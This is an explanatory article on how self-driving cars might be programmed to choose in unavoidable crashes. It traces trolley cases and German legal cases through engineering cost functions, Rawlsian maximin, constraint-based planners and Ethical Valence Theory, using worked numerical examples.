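# Self-driving cars and unavoidable harm: how they should choose, and whether machines can choose as well as people

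## From the runaway trolley to the self-driving car

A self-driving car is a car whose software does all the driving in the conditions its makers built it for, with no human watching the road. Like any other car, it can get into a position where no manoeuvre will prevent a collision. Usually one way of crashing is clearly better than the others, but occasionally every option is likely to injure or kill someone. This situation is an unavoidable-harm dilemma. A human driver would react in a fraction of a second, whereas a self-driving car runs code that engineers finished long before, so somebody has already decided, on purpose or by default, who bears the harm.

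Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about what a self-driving car should be programmed to do when it cannot avoid harming someone, and about who should decide. They also disagree about whether a machine could choose as well as a person in such a crash. Many of their examples come from trolley cases, thought experiments in which someone can save several people only by doing something that kills another person. Philosophers devised these cases for other purposes, and some of the confusion about cars comes from forgetting those purposes.

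### The driver, the bystander and the footbridge

The founding case comes from *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, an essay by the British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967). Foot described the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. She compared the driver with a judge facing a mob that holds five hostages and demands a culprit for a crime. Nobody knows who committed it, so the judge can save the hostages only by framing and executing an innocent man. In both stories, one person dies and five live. Foot wanted to know why most people would still be appalled at what the judge did, when she thought it obvious that the driver should steer towards the one man.

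One possible answer was the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic writers used in arguing about abortion. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect, even when it would be wrong to aim at that harm as a goal or a means. The driver does not need the man on the track to die and would have no reason to kill him if he survived, but the judge needs the death and would have to try again if the hanging failed.

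Foot had once found this conclusive. She changed her mind partly because of a case in which a hospital could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process would send lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. The sixth death would be only a side effect, and making the gas still seems wrong. Her own answer separates negative duties not to injure people from positive duties to help them, and treats negative duties as stricter. The driver will injure somebody whichever way the tram goes, so two negative duties conflict and he should do the least injury he can. The judge would be breaking a negative duty to carry out a positive one.

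Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, designed her best-known case to challenge that answer. In *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985), the driver faints and a passer-by is standing next to the switch. If the passer-by does nothing, he kills nobody but lets five people die; if he throws the switch, he kills one. Foot's ranking of duties seems to forbid throwing it, but Thomson thought he may. She then moved the scene to a footbridge, where the only way to stop the trolley is to push a very heavy man into its path. Everybody she asked said this would be wrong, although it would also kill one person to save five.

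Thomson's explanation relied on rights. The passer-by at the switch redirects an existing threat from five people onto one, and moving a trolley to another track does not in itself wrong anybody. Toppling a man off a bridge infringes his rights even if he comes to no harm. She admitted that she did not find it clear why morality should make an exception for redirecting a threat, but she thought it very plausible that it does.

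In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2023), the legal scholar Lando Kirchmair stresses that Foot and Thomson treated the right verdict in each case as known and looked for a principle that explained the whole set, not for advice to give tram drivers. An engineer therefore cannot take a rule directly from the cases. The cases do show that the number of deaths cannot be all that matters, since the verdicts change while the number stays the same. They also leave open whether the car is more like Foot's driver or Thomson's passer-by. A car already heading for five people looks more like the driver, because it will itself injure people whichever way it goes.

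### Two older cases from German criminal law

Lawyers had considered the problem earlier, using a car as the example. In 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler imagined a motorist who can no longer stop in time but can still steer. There are people straight ahead, to the left and to the right, and none of them can get out of the way. Kohler asked whether a court may punish the motorist for killing A, when B or C would have died had the car gone straight on, and he answered "certainly not".

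Hans Welzel's 1951 case is closer to Foot's. A freight wagon breaks loose on a steep mountain line and races towards a small station where a passenger train is standing. At the last minute, a railway official diverts the wagon onto the only siding, where it kills three workers, as the official expected. Welzel, too, held that the official was not culpable.

Both men were asking whether to punish one person, afterwards, for something done in an emergency. Kirchmair warns against reading their answers as instructions for software, because a lawmaker or programmer has to decide beforehand and for everybody. The difference is greater in German law, which treats whether an act was wrongful and whether the person who did it is to blame as separate questions. On the prevailing German view, the railway official acts unlawfully, but most scholars would still excuse him. That excuse seems hard to extend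 to a programmer who has months to think.

### How the question reached cars

The comparison between trolley cases and self-driving vehicles is older than the vehicles themselves. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, finds an early version in a 1996 book by the philosopher Frances Kamm. She imagined a self-driving ambulance whose makers must program it in advance either always to put reaching the hospital quickly first, even if that means hitting pedestrians, or never to do so. In 2009 Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen suggested that driverless trains might be among the first machines to encounter a trolley case. In 2015 Patrick Lin wrote in the collection *Autonomes Fahren* that the thought experiment "may now occur in the real world". Newspapers began discussing it at about the same time, and an online survey called the Moral Machine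 later presented cartoon versions of it to more than two million people.

Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, made the engineering case in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014). He argued that automated vehicles will almost certainly crash, that some of the decisions they make before a crash are moral ones, and that there is no obvious way to write human morals into software.

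His claim about crashes did not rely on faulty equipment. Even with perfect sensors and instant reactions, a car waiting at a red light with other cars on every side cannot escape a distracted lorry driver coming up behind. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, a position from which every possible movement ends in a collision. They accept that a car on a public road can lower the chance of entering one but cannot rule it out. One reason is that vehicles take time to stop, and nobody can reliably predict what all the surrounding traffic will do in that time. At 100 km/h a passenger car takes three seconds to stop and a loaded lorry eight, as Goodall noted in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014). Replacing every human driver would not rule out collisions either. In 2000, American roads saw 256,000 crashes with wildlife, 73,000 with pedestrians and 51,000 with cyclists.

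Goodall's doubt about encoding morals came from how literally computers follow instructions. A rule that a car must never harm a human would forbid hard braking, because it can give the occupants whiplash. A car told to minimise the cost of damage, if it had to hit one of two motorcyclists, would steer into the one wearing a helmet, because that rider is likely to need less medical care.

In the same year, the philosopher Jason Millar presented the example that people now most often associate with self-driving cars, in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). You are riding in a self-driving car on a single-lane mountain road, close to the entrance of a narrow tunnel, when a child runs out and trips in the middle of the lane. The car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill you. Millar called this the tunnel problem and asked how the car should react and who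 should decide. He thought writers had neglected the second question, and he doubted that designers were the right people to decide.

The tunnel problem differs from the older cases in an important way because one of the possible victims is the car's own passenger, who may have bought the car. The passenger also cannot intervene. Roger Crisp pointed out in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem* that the issue is how to program the car, and that a manual override does not help when there is no time to use it.

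### How a self-driving car picks a path

In the tunnel problem the car knows that the child will die if it goes straight on. A real car knows nothing of the kind. It works from estimates, in a cycle that runs several times a second:

1. Sensors such as cameras and radar measure where things are and how fast they are moving.
2. Software sorts what it has detected into classes: lorry, cyclist, pedestrian, plastic bag.
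3. A prediction model estimates what each moving thing will do over the next few seconds.
4. A program called the trajectory planner generates many paths the car could physically follow.
5. The planner scores each path with a formula called the cost function, and the lowest score wins.
6. The car follows the winning path for a fraction of a second, and then the cycle starts again with fresh measurements.

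This cycle has no separate step for moral dilemmas. The software follows the same steps for the child in the tunnel mouth as for a parked van. Any ethics in the system lies mostly in how heavily the cost function weighs one kind of harm against another.

Goodall wrote down a simple version. For each path, list the possible outcomes, multiply the severity of each by its probability, and add up the results:

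$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

Here X is the set of outcomes that could follow from one path, s(x) is the severity of outcome x, and P is the probability of x if the car takes that path. Engineers define risk as severity times probability, so the score is the path's total risk.

He illustrated it with a bus that veers into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash for the car alone. It can hit the bus head-on, which would be a moderate crash for both. Or it can try to squeeze past, which works only if the bus swings back into its own lane. The bus probably will not, and the resulting glancing collision would be worse than the head-on one. Goodall gave no figures, so the ones below are invented to show the mechanism.

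| Path | Harm to the car's occupants | Score counting only the occupants | Score adding 40 points whenever the car hits the bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off the bridge | 80, certain | 80 | 80 |
| Head-on into the bus | 50, certain | 50 | 90 |
| Squeeze past | 90, with probability 0.9 | 81 | 117 |

The car hits the bus if the formula counts only the people in the car, but goes off the bridge if the formula also counts the people in the bus. The physics and the probabilities are the same in both cases. This is why Goodall called the outcomes and their probabilities the hardest part technically and the severity function the hardest part morally.

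The probabilities are also uncertain. The car cannot tell how many people are in the bus or whether the bus driver has just woken up. Its software may mistake a pedestrian for something else, and even when it classifies her correctly, it has to guess whether she is about to step off the kerb. Some safe manoeuvres look like the start of a crash, such as when a driver speeds towards a stationary queue and moves into a turning lane at the last moment. When researchers at Virginia Tech recorded ordinary driving, they had to check video of drivers' faces for alarm to tell such manoeuvres from near misses. A car that treated every such case as an emergency would keep swerving, which is itself dangerous.

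Many newer systems use a trained neural network for several of these steps, and its weightings are much harder to interpret than a formula. In 2014, Goodall noted the risk that a manufacturer could hide a preference for its own customers inside such a network, and that people could detect it only from long-run crash figures.

### When the human is supposed to take over

How much of this falls to the software depends on the level of automation. The Society of Automotive Engineers grades cars from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), and levels 3 and 4 matter most here. At level 3 the car drives itself, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. At level 4 no one needs to take over as long as the car stays within the conditions it was designed for. Goodall's papers use an older American government scale that stops at 4, but its level 3 is much the same.

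In Goodall's view, the human driver of a level 3 car will rarely have time to make the moral decision. American highway design guidance allows a driver 200 to 400 metres to notice and respond to something unusual, which takes 7 to 14 seconds at 100 km/h, and radar at the time had a range of about nine seconds. Drivers also stop paying attention. In one test-track study of cars that could hold their own lane, a quarter of the participants read while the automation was on. So in a sudden emergency the software will usually still be in control, at level 3 as well as at level 4.

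### Why code is different from a reflex

Software has advantages over a human driver in the last seconds before a crash. The driver has a narrow field of view, little practice at the limits of the car's grip and almost no time to react. A computer can compare braking alone with braking while swerving, and choose whichever does less damage.

People usually give a driver in an unavoidable crash the benefit of the doubt, as the Eno Center for Transportation observed in *Clarity for the Automated Vehicle Ethics Debate*, but a self-driving car lacks that excuse because its code may fix the outcome beforehand. Goodall notes that somebody coded the car's logic "months or years ago". Kirchmair similarly writes that societies have until now accepted such accidents as fate, and that a split-second reaction is not comparable with a decision someone has thought over.

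Unlike a driver's single swerve, a line in the cost function applies in every car that runs the software. Kirchmair argues that over millions of cars and kilometres, even very unlikely situations become more likely to occur somewhere. Leaving the matter out of the code does not avoid the choice, since the planner will still give some path the lowest score, and a car that could have saved people and did not has let them die. The question also arises when the stakes are much smaller. Goodall's *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* (2014) considers a car that must choose whether to expose its passengers to a small risk to spare other road users an equal or greater one.

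### Three meanings of "as good as a human"

If code is going to replace a driver's reflexes, it is reasonable to ask whether the code does as well as a human would. People who ask this can mean three different things, and a car might succeed on one and fail on another.

They may mean that the car should choose as people choose. Researchers can test this with surveys, driving simulators or recordings of real crashes, but these sources disagree. Goodall gave the example of a driver who pushes a neighbouring car into oncoming traffic to avoid a collision. Software that learned from recordings of such crashes would learn to do the same, though few people would defend that choice when calm. Anyone judging whether a car matches human choices must first decide whether to compare it with what people do under pressure or with what people endorse afterwards.

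The claim that a self-driving car can choose as well as a person may mean that judges rate its choices no worse than a person's. The car can then differ from most people and still pass. In the strictest form, a moral Turing test, the judges do not know which answer came from the machine. Goodall describes an early model related to this idea, the Metric of Evil, which the US Army funded. It adds up the estimated evil of each consequence of a battlefield action. A panel of experts rates a set of test cases, and the developers adjust the weights until the model's output agrees with the panel. The model can identify the worse of two actions, but it gives the user no evidence for that verdict. Judges can rate a program like this highly even if it does not reason as they do, and it will repeat their mistakes.

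The remaining meaning is that the car should cause no more harm on the road than human drivers do. Testing this takes a great deal of driving. In the United States in 2009, vehicles crashed about once every 160,000 miles. If a self-driving car were exactly that safe, its chance of covering m miles without a crash would be about e^(−m/160,000), which falls to 1% at roughly 725,000 miles. If a car drives that far without a crash or human help, we can therefore conclude with 99% confidence that it crashes less often than people do. For fatal crashes the distance is 300 million miles. When Goodall wrote, no automated vehicle had covered either distance without human help.

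Total road deaths can fall while harm shifts from one group to another. Lin has argued that such a fall might still be unacceptable if more cyclists died as a result. And if unavoidable-harm dilemmas are rare, they will barely affect the total, so a car could be much safer than human drivers overall and still do something indefensible in one of them.

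## Programming a moral theory: least harm, the worst off, and fixed prohibitions

A cost function needs figures for how bad each kind of harm is, and one proposal is to take them from a moral theory. Designers would state a rule for crashes, write it as an algorithm and have the car apply it whenever every path ends in a collision. The proposed rules differ mainly in these cases, since in ordinary traffic any of them will make a car slow down and head for open road.

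In a hypothetical case, two pedestrians step into the road in front of a self-driving car with one occupant, and the car cannot stop in time. If it brakes in its lane, it will hit both pedestrians, and each will have a 0.30 chance of dying. If it swerves into the next lane, it will hit a cyclist, who will have a 0.45 chance of dying. If it steers into a wall, the occupant will have a 0.50 chance of dying. Nobody else is at risk on any path, and death is the only harm that counts.

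| Path | Who may die | Expected deaths | Highest risk to any one person | Expected deaths outside the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | Two pedestrians, 0.30 each | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Swerve into the next lane | Cyclist, 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Steer into the wall | Occupant, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

A car that minimises expected deaths hits the cyclist. One that minimises the highest risk to any one person brakes and hits the pedestrians, and one that gives priority to people outside the car drives into the wall. All three cars have the same sensors and estimates, so better engineering would not make them act the same way.

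A car can follow such a rule without understanding it. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, argue that a computer manipulates numbers without understanding what they stand for, so it cannot deliberate about dignity or fairness. They say people who call it a moral agent are projecting human qualities onto it. On this view, the designers do all the moral reasoning, and their job is to limit the harm the car can do.

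### The least total harm

Under harm minimisation, everyone's safety counts equally and the car takes the path with the lowest expected total injury. The best argument for this rule is that it gives each person the best chance of surviving if nobody knows beforehand which position they will be in. Suppose you will be one of the four people in the example, with an equal chance of being each. Your risk of death is 0.60 ÷ 4 = 0.15 if the car brakes, 0.125 if it hits the wall and about 0.11 if it hits the cyclist. By that reasoning, even the cyclist should have agreed to the swerve in advance.

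The rule is only as good as its injury predictions. Pickering and Burnham (2022), in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, built a simulated steering system to supply them. Their car, with up to two people in it, must hit either a rigid barrier or a group of pedestrians. The system works as follows:

1. It predicts the speed at impact. A car doing 20 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² over the last 10 metres hits at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 10) = 17.3 m/s, or about 62 km/h. Braking has removed only 13% of its speed.
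2. It estimates harm to the pedestrians from that speed, using records of past collisions.
3. It estimates harm to the occupants from how far the front of the car will crumple. The model treats the car as a mass on a spring, with the spring's stiffness fitted to a detailed computer simulation of a 2010 Toyota Yaris. Up to 0.59 metres, the crumple zone absorbs the crash and the risk is low. Beyond that, the risk climbs.
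4. It converts both estimates into costs on a common scale, using fuzzy logic, a technique that lets a value count as partly "low" and partly "high".
5. It allows for the number of people on each path and steers towards the lower cost.

Modelled as a mass on a spring, the car crumples in proportion to its speed and to the square root of its mass. Two occupants raise its mass from 1,247 to 1,407 kilograms, so it crumples about 6% more at the same speed. A second passenger therefore makes hitting the barrier worse, because there is one more person to hurt and the car hits harder.

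The common scale in step 4 requires a moral judgement, because somebody has to decide how many centimetres of crumpled bonnet are as bad as a given speed of impact with a pedestrian. Pickering and Burnham also hold the pedestrian's age and the type of vehicle fixed, although both affect who survives.

The data are also limited. One of the British studies they use recorded only 108 collisions with pedestrians, across the whole range of speeds. Even if all 108 had happened at the same speed, an estimated death rate of about one half would have a standard error of roughly 0.05. That is as large as the gap between the cyclist and the wall in the example, so a harm-minimising car would often be choosing between two strangers based on statistical noise.

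Some people would object to minimizing harm even if cars could predict it perfectly. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) argues that harm is not the only thing that matters in a crash. He starts with a surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five. Most people think this would be wrong, even though more people would live.

Keeling then applies the point to driving. A motorcyclist has fallen and is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If a nearby self-driving car brakes, the skid will kill people in the crowd. If the car accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill him but deflect the skid and save them. A car programmed only to minimise harm has to ram him. Keeling thinks that is too much to demand, and that it matters whether the car does the harm or merely lets it happen.

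A defender of harm minimisation could limit the rule to cars that are about to crash, with no duty to intervene in other people's crashes. In the motorcyclist's case, the car poses no danger unless it chooses to intervene, whereas in the three-option example it will injure somebody whichever way it goes, as Foot's tram driver would. All three options do harm, so the distinction between doing and allowing harm gives no reason to prefer one. But the cyclist can still object that she was safe until the car turned towards her, which a rule that only adds up harms does not take into account.

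### The worst-off person

Derek Leben, an American philosopher, proposed a different rule in 2017. He took it from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would agree to behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing which position in society they would occupy. Rawls thought they would choose maximin, the rule that picks the option whose worst-off person fares best. Leben applies this to the people around the car. If p_i(a) is person i's chance of survival when the car takes action a, the car should choose

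$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \min_i \; p_i(a)$$

In the three-option example, the lowest chance of survival is 0.70 if the car brakes, 0.55 if it hits the cyclist and 0.50 if it hits the wall, so a car following maximin would brake.

In the fuller version, from Leben's *Ethics for Robots* (2019), the car estimates a harm value between 0 and 1 for each person on each path. This value depends on the relative speed and angle of the collision, how much protection the person has, and perhaps the person's size and age. If the car cannot measure size or age, it uses an average.

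The car then has to combine several harm values into one score. In Leben's example, a path exposes the car's occupant to a harm of 10 and a cyclist to a harm of 80. A utilitarian rule adds the two and scores the path 90. A purely selfish rule counts only the occupant's harm and scores it 10. Leben's rule uses the harm to the worst-off person and scores it 80.

Leben also shows how to build this into a navigation system. The planner treats the surroundings as a landscape in which the destination is a hollow and each obstacle is a hill. The height of each hill represents the harm to the worst-off person in a collision with that obstacle, and the car rolls downhill around the hills. Leben admits that a deep enough hollow can pull the car over a hill, which means a strong enough goal can outweigh the duty not to hurt someone. He accepts this as a drawback of his theory.

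Leben at first proposed that when two actions tie because their worst outcomes are equally bad, the car should ignore every person who shares that outcome and compare the rest. In a standard trolley case, this makes the car indifferent between one death and five, so it tosses a coin. The rule can also go wrong when nobody's interests conflict. For example, two actions might give three people payoffs of (1, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 2). The first is better for the second person and worse for nobody, but if the car ignores all the 1s, only 2s remain, so the car treats the two actions as equal.

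Leben therefore switched to leximin, which deletes one tied value from each side at a time. That leaves (2, 2) against (1, 2), so the first action is better. Leximin also favors saving the five in the trolley case. The number of people harmed now matters, but only when comparing harms of exactly equal size.

That restriction leads to the rule's hardest cases. Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) works through one with four pedestrians in the road and a wall beside it. If the car carries on, each pedestrian's chance of survival falls from 0.99 to 0.05. If it swerves, the passenger's falls from 0.99 to 0.01. Under maximin, the car drives into the pedestrians because 0.05 is higher than 0.01. The expected number of deaths is about 3.8, compared with about 1.0 if the car hits the wall. If the 0.05 and 0.01 were swapped, the car would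 swerve.

The same thing happens in the three-option example. If there are twenty pedestrians instead of two, each still facing a 0.30 chance of death, the expected number of deaths from braking rises to six. A car following maximin still brakes, because no single pedestrian is worse off than the cyclist would be.

Leben would answer that adding up benefits and losses across people allows small benefits to many to outweigh a terrible loss to one, which that person could reasonably refuse to accept. Philosophical Disquisitions reports two more of his replies. People who did not know who they would turn out to be might find the result less odd, and every moral rule gives some odd results if a machine follows it without exception. The last point is true, but it does not help in choosing between rules, because it applies equally to all of them.

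Geoff Keeling has also criticised Leben's algorithm directly. Part of his argument is about what the people behind the veil would want. Decision theorists usually assume that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, then there is some chance of C small enough to be worth taking for the sake of A:

$$(1-\varepsilon)A + \varepsilon C \succ B \quad \text{for some } \varepsilon > 0$$

Anyone who drives to work to arrive ten minutes early instead of on time accepts some risk of dying on the way. A person who applied maximin to the final outcomes would refuse that gamble however small the risk, because the worst possible outcome is still death.

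Leben's car avoids this paralysis because it compares chances of survival, not survival itself. Keeling objects that a probability of survival is not obviously one of what Rawls called primary goods, the things people want whatever else they want, though survival itself plausibly is. The people behind the veil are really choosing between gambles, so Leben has to explain why they would weigh the odds for each person but ignore them when comparing one person with another.

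What leximin recommends also depends on the information available to the car. Keeling notes that with complete information, leximin saves the greater number in a choice between many people and one. Suppose the car with twenty pedestrians ahead knew exactly which six would die if it braked, and that the cyclist would die if it swerved. Leximin would cancel one death against another, leaving five more deaths on the pedestrians' side, so the car would swerve. It would do so even though braking would still kill six people and swerving would be worse than before, because the cyclist would be certain to die. When the same rule was applied to risks, the car braked.

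Philosophers were debating this objection to Rawls long before self-driving cars. Behind the veil of ignorance, someone who thinks they have an equal chance of being anyone does best by maximising average well-being, which leads back to the calculation that favoured hitting the cyclist. Rawls's defenders usually reply that the veil hides those probabilities. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that the parties would not choose maximin even if it does. If Gustafsson is right, Leben needs another foundation for the rule. Leben could still defend it directly by arguing that no one should bear a grave risk so that others can escape lesser ones.

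Leben predicts that over millions of journeys a utilitarian car would have fewer collisions, while his might have fewer fatal ones. He suggests testing this with a simulation. But if both cars face the same choices and use the same probabilities of death, the one that minimises expected deaths cannot do worse on that measure in any single dilemma. Leben's car could do better only by affecting which dilemmas arise.

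### Prohibitions and strict rankings

Harm minimisation and maximin both give each possible path a single score. Engineers can also use constraints, which rule out a path instead of just lowering its score, however good it is in other respects. Deontologists, philosophers who think some acts are wrong whatever their results, understand prohibitions in a similar way.

J. Christian Gerdes and Sarah Thornton, of Stanford University, use both constraints and costs in their contribution to *Autonomes Fahren*. They make avoiding collisions a constraint and obeying traffic law a cost. They give the law the weaker status because people already treat it with some flexibility, and a car that never did so would hold up traffic. Google's self-driving cars at the time would exceed the speed limit if the operator told them to. As Pickering and Burnham describe the design, passenger comfort and progress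 along the planned path are also costs, while limits on how sharply the car can steer are constraints.

Thornton later tested speed controllers that slowed a real car on a closed course according to how likely a pedestrian was to cross (*Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, 2018). The tests involved encounters the car could still manage safely.

An unavoidable-harm dilemma breaks the design, because no path satisfies the constraint. A planner with an unbreakable rule against hitting anything would find no solution and return no path at all. Control engineers get round this by letting the planner break a constraint at a price:

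$$\min_{u,\,s} \; J(u) + \sum_i w_i s_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(u) \le s_i, \;\; s_i \ge 0$$

Here u is the steering and braking plan and J is its ordinary cost. Constraint i is satisfied when g_i(u) is zero or less, s_i is the amount by which the car breaks it, and w_i is the penalty for doing so. If the penalties are very large, the car satisfies every constraint whenever it can. When it cannot, the sizes of the penalties determine who gets hit. The duties therefore stop being absolute in the situation people most wanted them for, and the car goes back to comparing costs.

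In the three-option example, whoever sets the penalties makes the moral choice in advance. If the penalty for hitting a person outside the car is far higher than the penalty for hitting a wall, the car will hit the wall.

Some designers avoid comparing penalties by ranking the goals in strict order. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) describe a controller that ranks road users by priority. It first finds the paths that minimize risk to the highest group, then chooses among them the path with the least risk to the next group. If pedestrians and cyclists come first in our example, the car hits the wall, since that is the only path that puts none of them at risk. If the occupant comes first, braking and swerving tie at zero, so the car compares the risks to people outside and hits the cyclist, because 0.45 is lower than 0.60.

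A strict ranking is easy to state and to check, but no amount of a lower-ranked good can outweigh any amount of a higher-ranked one. If pedestrians rank first, the car would accept a 0.50 chance of the occupant's death to spare a pedestrian a risk of 0.001. Engineers can program the planner to treat risks below some threshold as zero, but choosing the threshold means making the trade-off they were trying to avoid.

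Designers can also rank abstract principles. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes software that uses a ranking of principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property". A separate component marks which principles each action would break, and the program takes the least unethical action. Engineers can verify such a system before it is used, at least for situations they can predict. In an unavoidable-harm dilemma, however, every path breaks "do no harm", so a crude version might reject the wall because hitting it also damages property. To do better, the program must measure how much harm each path does, so the designers still need one of the earlier rules.

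Li and Okhrin themselves use a constraint that an agent learns to respect through trial and error. The agent earns rewards for driving well and learns to keep its "ethical risk", the probability of a collision combined with the harm it would do, below a fixed limit. They trained it on recordings of real traffic, and it reduced this risk more than the systems they compared it with, while still driving well. But the limit applies to a total averaged over many drives, so it doesn't forbid any particular act. An agent could stay under the limit and still occasionally steer at an uninvolved bystander.

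The most specific prohibition in this literature covers that act. Evans and colleagues propose that a car in a dilemma should keep to the traffic code and should not endanger road users who played no part in creating the situation. These people may not know anything is wrong and never chose to take part. Within those limits, the car would minimise the largest expected harm to any one person, while keeping the expected harm to everyone else below a danger threshold.

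The prohibition rules out hitting the cyclist but doesn't decide between braking and hitting the wall. If the designers add harm minimisation, the car hits the wall, because the harm is 0.50, against 0.60 for braking. If they add maximin, as Evans and colleagues do, the car brakes, provided 0.30 is below the danger threshold.

The ban takes account of the cyclist's complaint, which harm minimisation could not, but it too has awkward cases. Its proponents would forbid the car to use the pavement in any situation, even when the pavement is empty and using it would save everybody. They could reply that the car can never be sure the pavement is empty and that pedestrians need one place where they can rely on not meeting a car. That reply is fair for a busy street but weaker for a deserted road at night.

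The ban is also stricter than most people's judgement about trolleys. Thomson thought the passer-by may turn the trolley towards the one workman on the side track to save five, though he is no more involved than the cyclist. The ban requires someone to decide who counts as involved, too. The two pedestrians stepped into the road, but perhaps they did so because a parked lorry hid the car.

### Weighing everyone's claim

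Evans and colleagues offer the ban as part of a larger scheme, Ethical Valence Theory. The theory starts from the idea that everyone near the car has a claim on how it behaves, and that the car should satisfy as many of these claims as it can. When it cannot satisfy them all, three things determine the outcome.

The strength of a person's claim depends on the harm they face. For person k, the software takes the change in velocity the crash would cause and multiplies it by a constant for how vulnerable that kind of road user is:

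$$h_k = c_k \,\lVert v_{\text{after}} - v_{\text{before}} \rVert$$

The constant puts a pedestrian and a driver on the same scale, based on their chances of serious injury. The software then averages over the possible outcomes of each action to get that action's expected harm.

The designers also give each person a valence, a weight that reflects what the public would find acceptable and might, for instance, be higher for pedestrians. Finally, they choose a profile, the rule that combines harms and valences into a decision. Under the utilitarian profile, the car minimises the weighted sum of expected harms. Under the "risk-averse altruist" profile, it favours the person with the highest valence unless this puts the passenger at severe risk.

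In the three-option example, the choice depends heavily on the valences. If the expected harms are the probabilities of death, and everyone outside the car has a weight of w against the occupant's 1, the utilitarian profile scores braking at 0.60w, the cyclist at 0.45w and the wall at 0.50. With equal weights, the car hits the cyclist. Once w passes 0.50 ÷ 0.45, or about 1.11, it hits the wall instead, which moves the danger from the cyclist to the occupant. The car brakes only if the pedestrians are given less weight than the cyclist, by enough to offset there being two of them.

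An egalitarian profile multiplies each person's weighted harm by a measure of how unequal the harms are, to stop the car from putting all the harm on one person. But if the measure is the variance between road users, an action that harmed everybody equally would have no variance and would score zero, however terrible it was. The formula also needs a term for the total harm.

The theory's strength is that people can see and change its moral assumptions. Evans and colleagues do not claim that any profile is correct. They expect regulators and engineers to revise both profiles and valences as public attitudes and the law change, and they admit that a profile is easier to program than to justify. To set the weights, they suggest agreeing on the right answers to a set of standard cases and then looking for weights that reproduce them. This method keeps the car consistent with its makers' judgements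 but gives no reason to think those judgements are right.

Valences carry a further risk because the example criteria include age groups and genders as well as types of road user. Evans and colleagues say they do not want to favour the people a society happens to like, but nothing in the formula prevents it, and the law may forbid some of these criteria. Leben would let a car use physical facts that affect survival, but never social ones such as occupation or religion. He thinks one could even defend weighting survival by the years of healthy life a person has left, though he calls this "skating on thin ice".

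### The helmet and the seat belt

Physical facts also cause problems, and the best-known objection to crash algorithms concerns one of them, whether a motorcyclist is wearing a helmet. In an early version, Goodall's cost-minimising car steered into the motorcyclist with the helmet. The problem remains if the car counts lives instead of money. Helmets reduce deaths by 22 to 42%, according to the American road safety agency. If a crash gives a bareheaded rider a 0.50 chance of dying, a rider with a helmet has a chance between 0.29 and 0.39. A car that must hit one of them will hit the rider with the helmet, whether it minimises expected deaths or follows maximin.

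Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, give a version with seat belts. A car that cannot stop will hit a vehicle whose passenger is not wearing a belt unless it diverts into one whose passenger is. Diverting would save the most lives, but they consider it immoral because it rewards recklessness. They conclude that a decent program would have to follow an "ugly disjunctive rule", with many separate conditions, instead of one simple principle. A car can detect a helmet but rarely a stranger's seat belt. It could, however, identify a make of car with a good safety record, and a rule of saving the most lives would direct it towards that car.

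Part of the objection is that people may stop protecting themselves if algorithms steer towards protected people. Leben calls this "just silly", and he is right that the incentive is small, because a rider is far more likely to have an ordinary crash, in which the helmet helps, than to be one of two possible targets in a dilemma. Refusing a helmet for this reason would be like refusing a seat belt because belts occasionally injure people. Philosophical Disquisitions raises the same objection to maximin, which can reward whoever is most likely to die.

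The complaint about fairness is harder to dismiss. The rider bought a helmet, perhaps because the law required it, and the car hits her because she is wearing it. Leben replies that words like "target" and "punish" are misleading, since the program is designed to make the lowest chance of survival as high as possible, not to harm anyone. He adds that if people behind the veil would choose leximin, its results are fair by definition. The first reply shows that the program isn't designed to harm the rider, but her complaint was about who bears the danger. The second works only for someone who already accepts the argument from the veil.

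Designers could address her complaint by calculating everyone's risk as if they were wearing the protection the law requires. The two riders would then have equal calculated risks, and the car would choose between them at random. With the figures above, this would raise the expected number of deaths in that crash from 0.29–0.39 to about 0.40–0.45.

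## Sharing risk fairly in every manoeuvre

The rules so far apply when a crash has become unavoidable, a situation most cars will never face. But every car puts people at risk whenever it moves. If it passes a cyclist with one metre to spare instead of two, probably nothing will happen, but the cyclist is slightly less safe and the passengers arrive slightly sooner. Some engineers and philosophers think the main moral question about self-driving cars is how they should share out risks like these. On this view, an unavoidable-harm dilemma is the same problem with much higher risks.

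### From trolley cases to risk management

Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, argued for this change of subject. He worried that critics could dismiss all research on the ethics of self-driving cars by attacking the trolley problem, which offers only two options with certain outcomes. A real car in Millar's tunnel has more choices. It could brake and swerve as far as possible without touching the wall, and the child might move just enough to survive.

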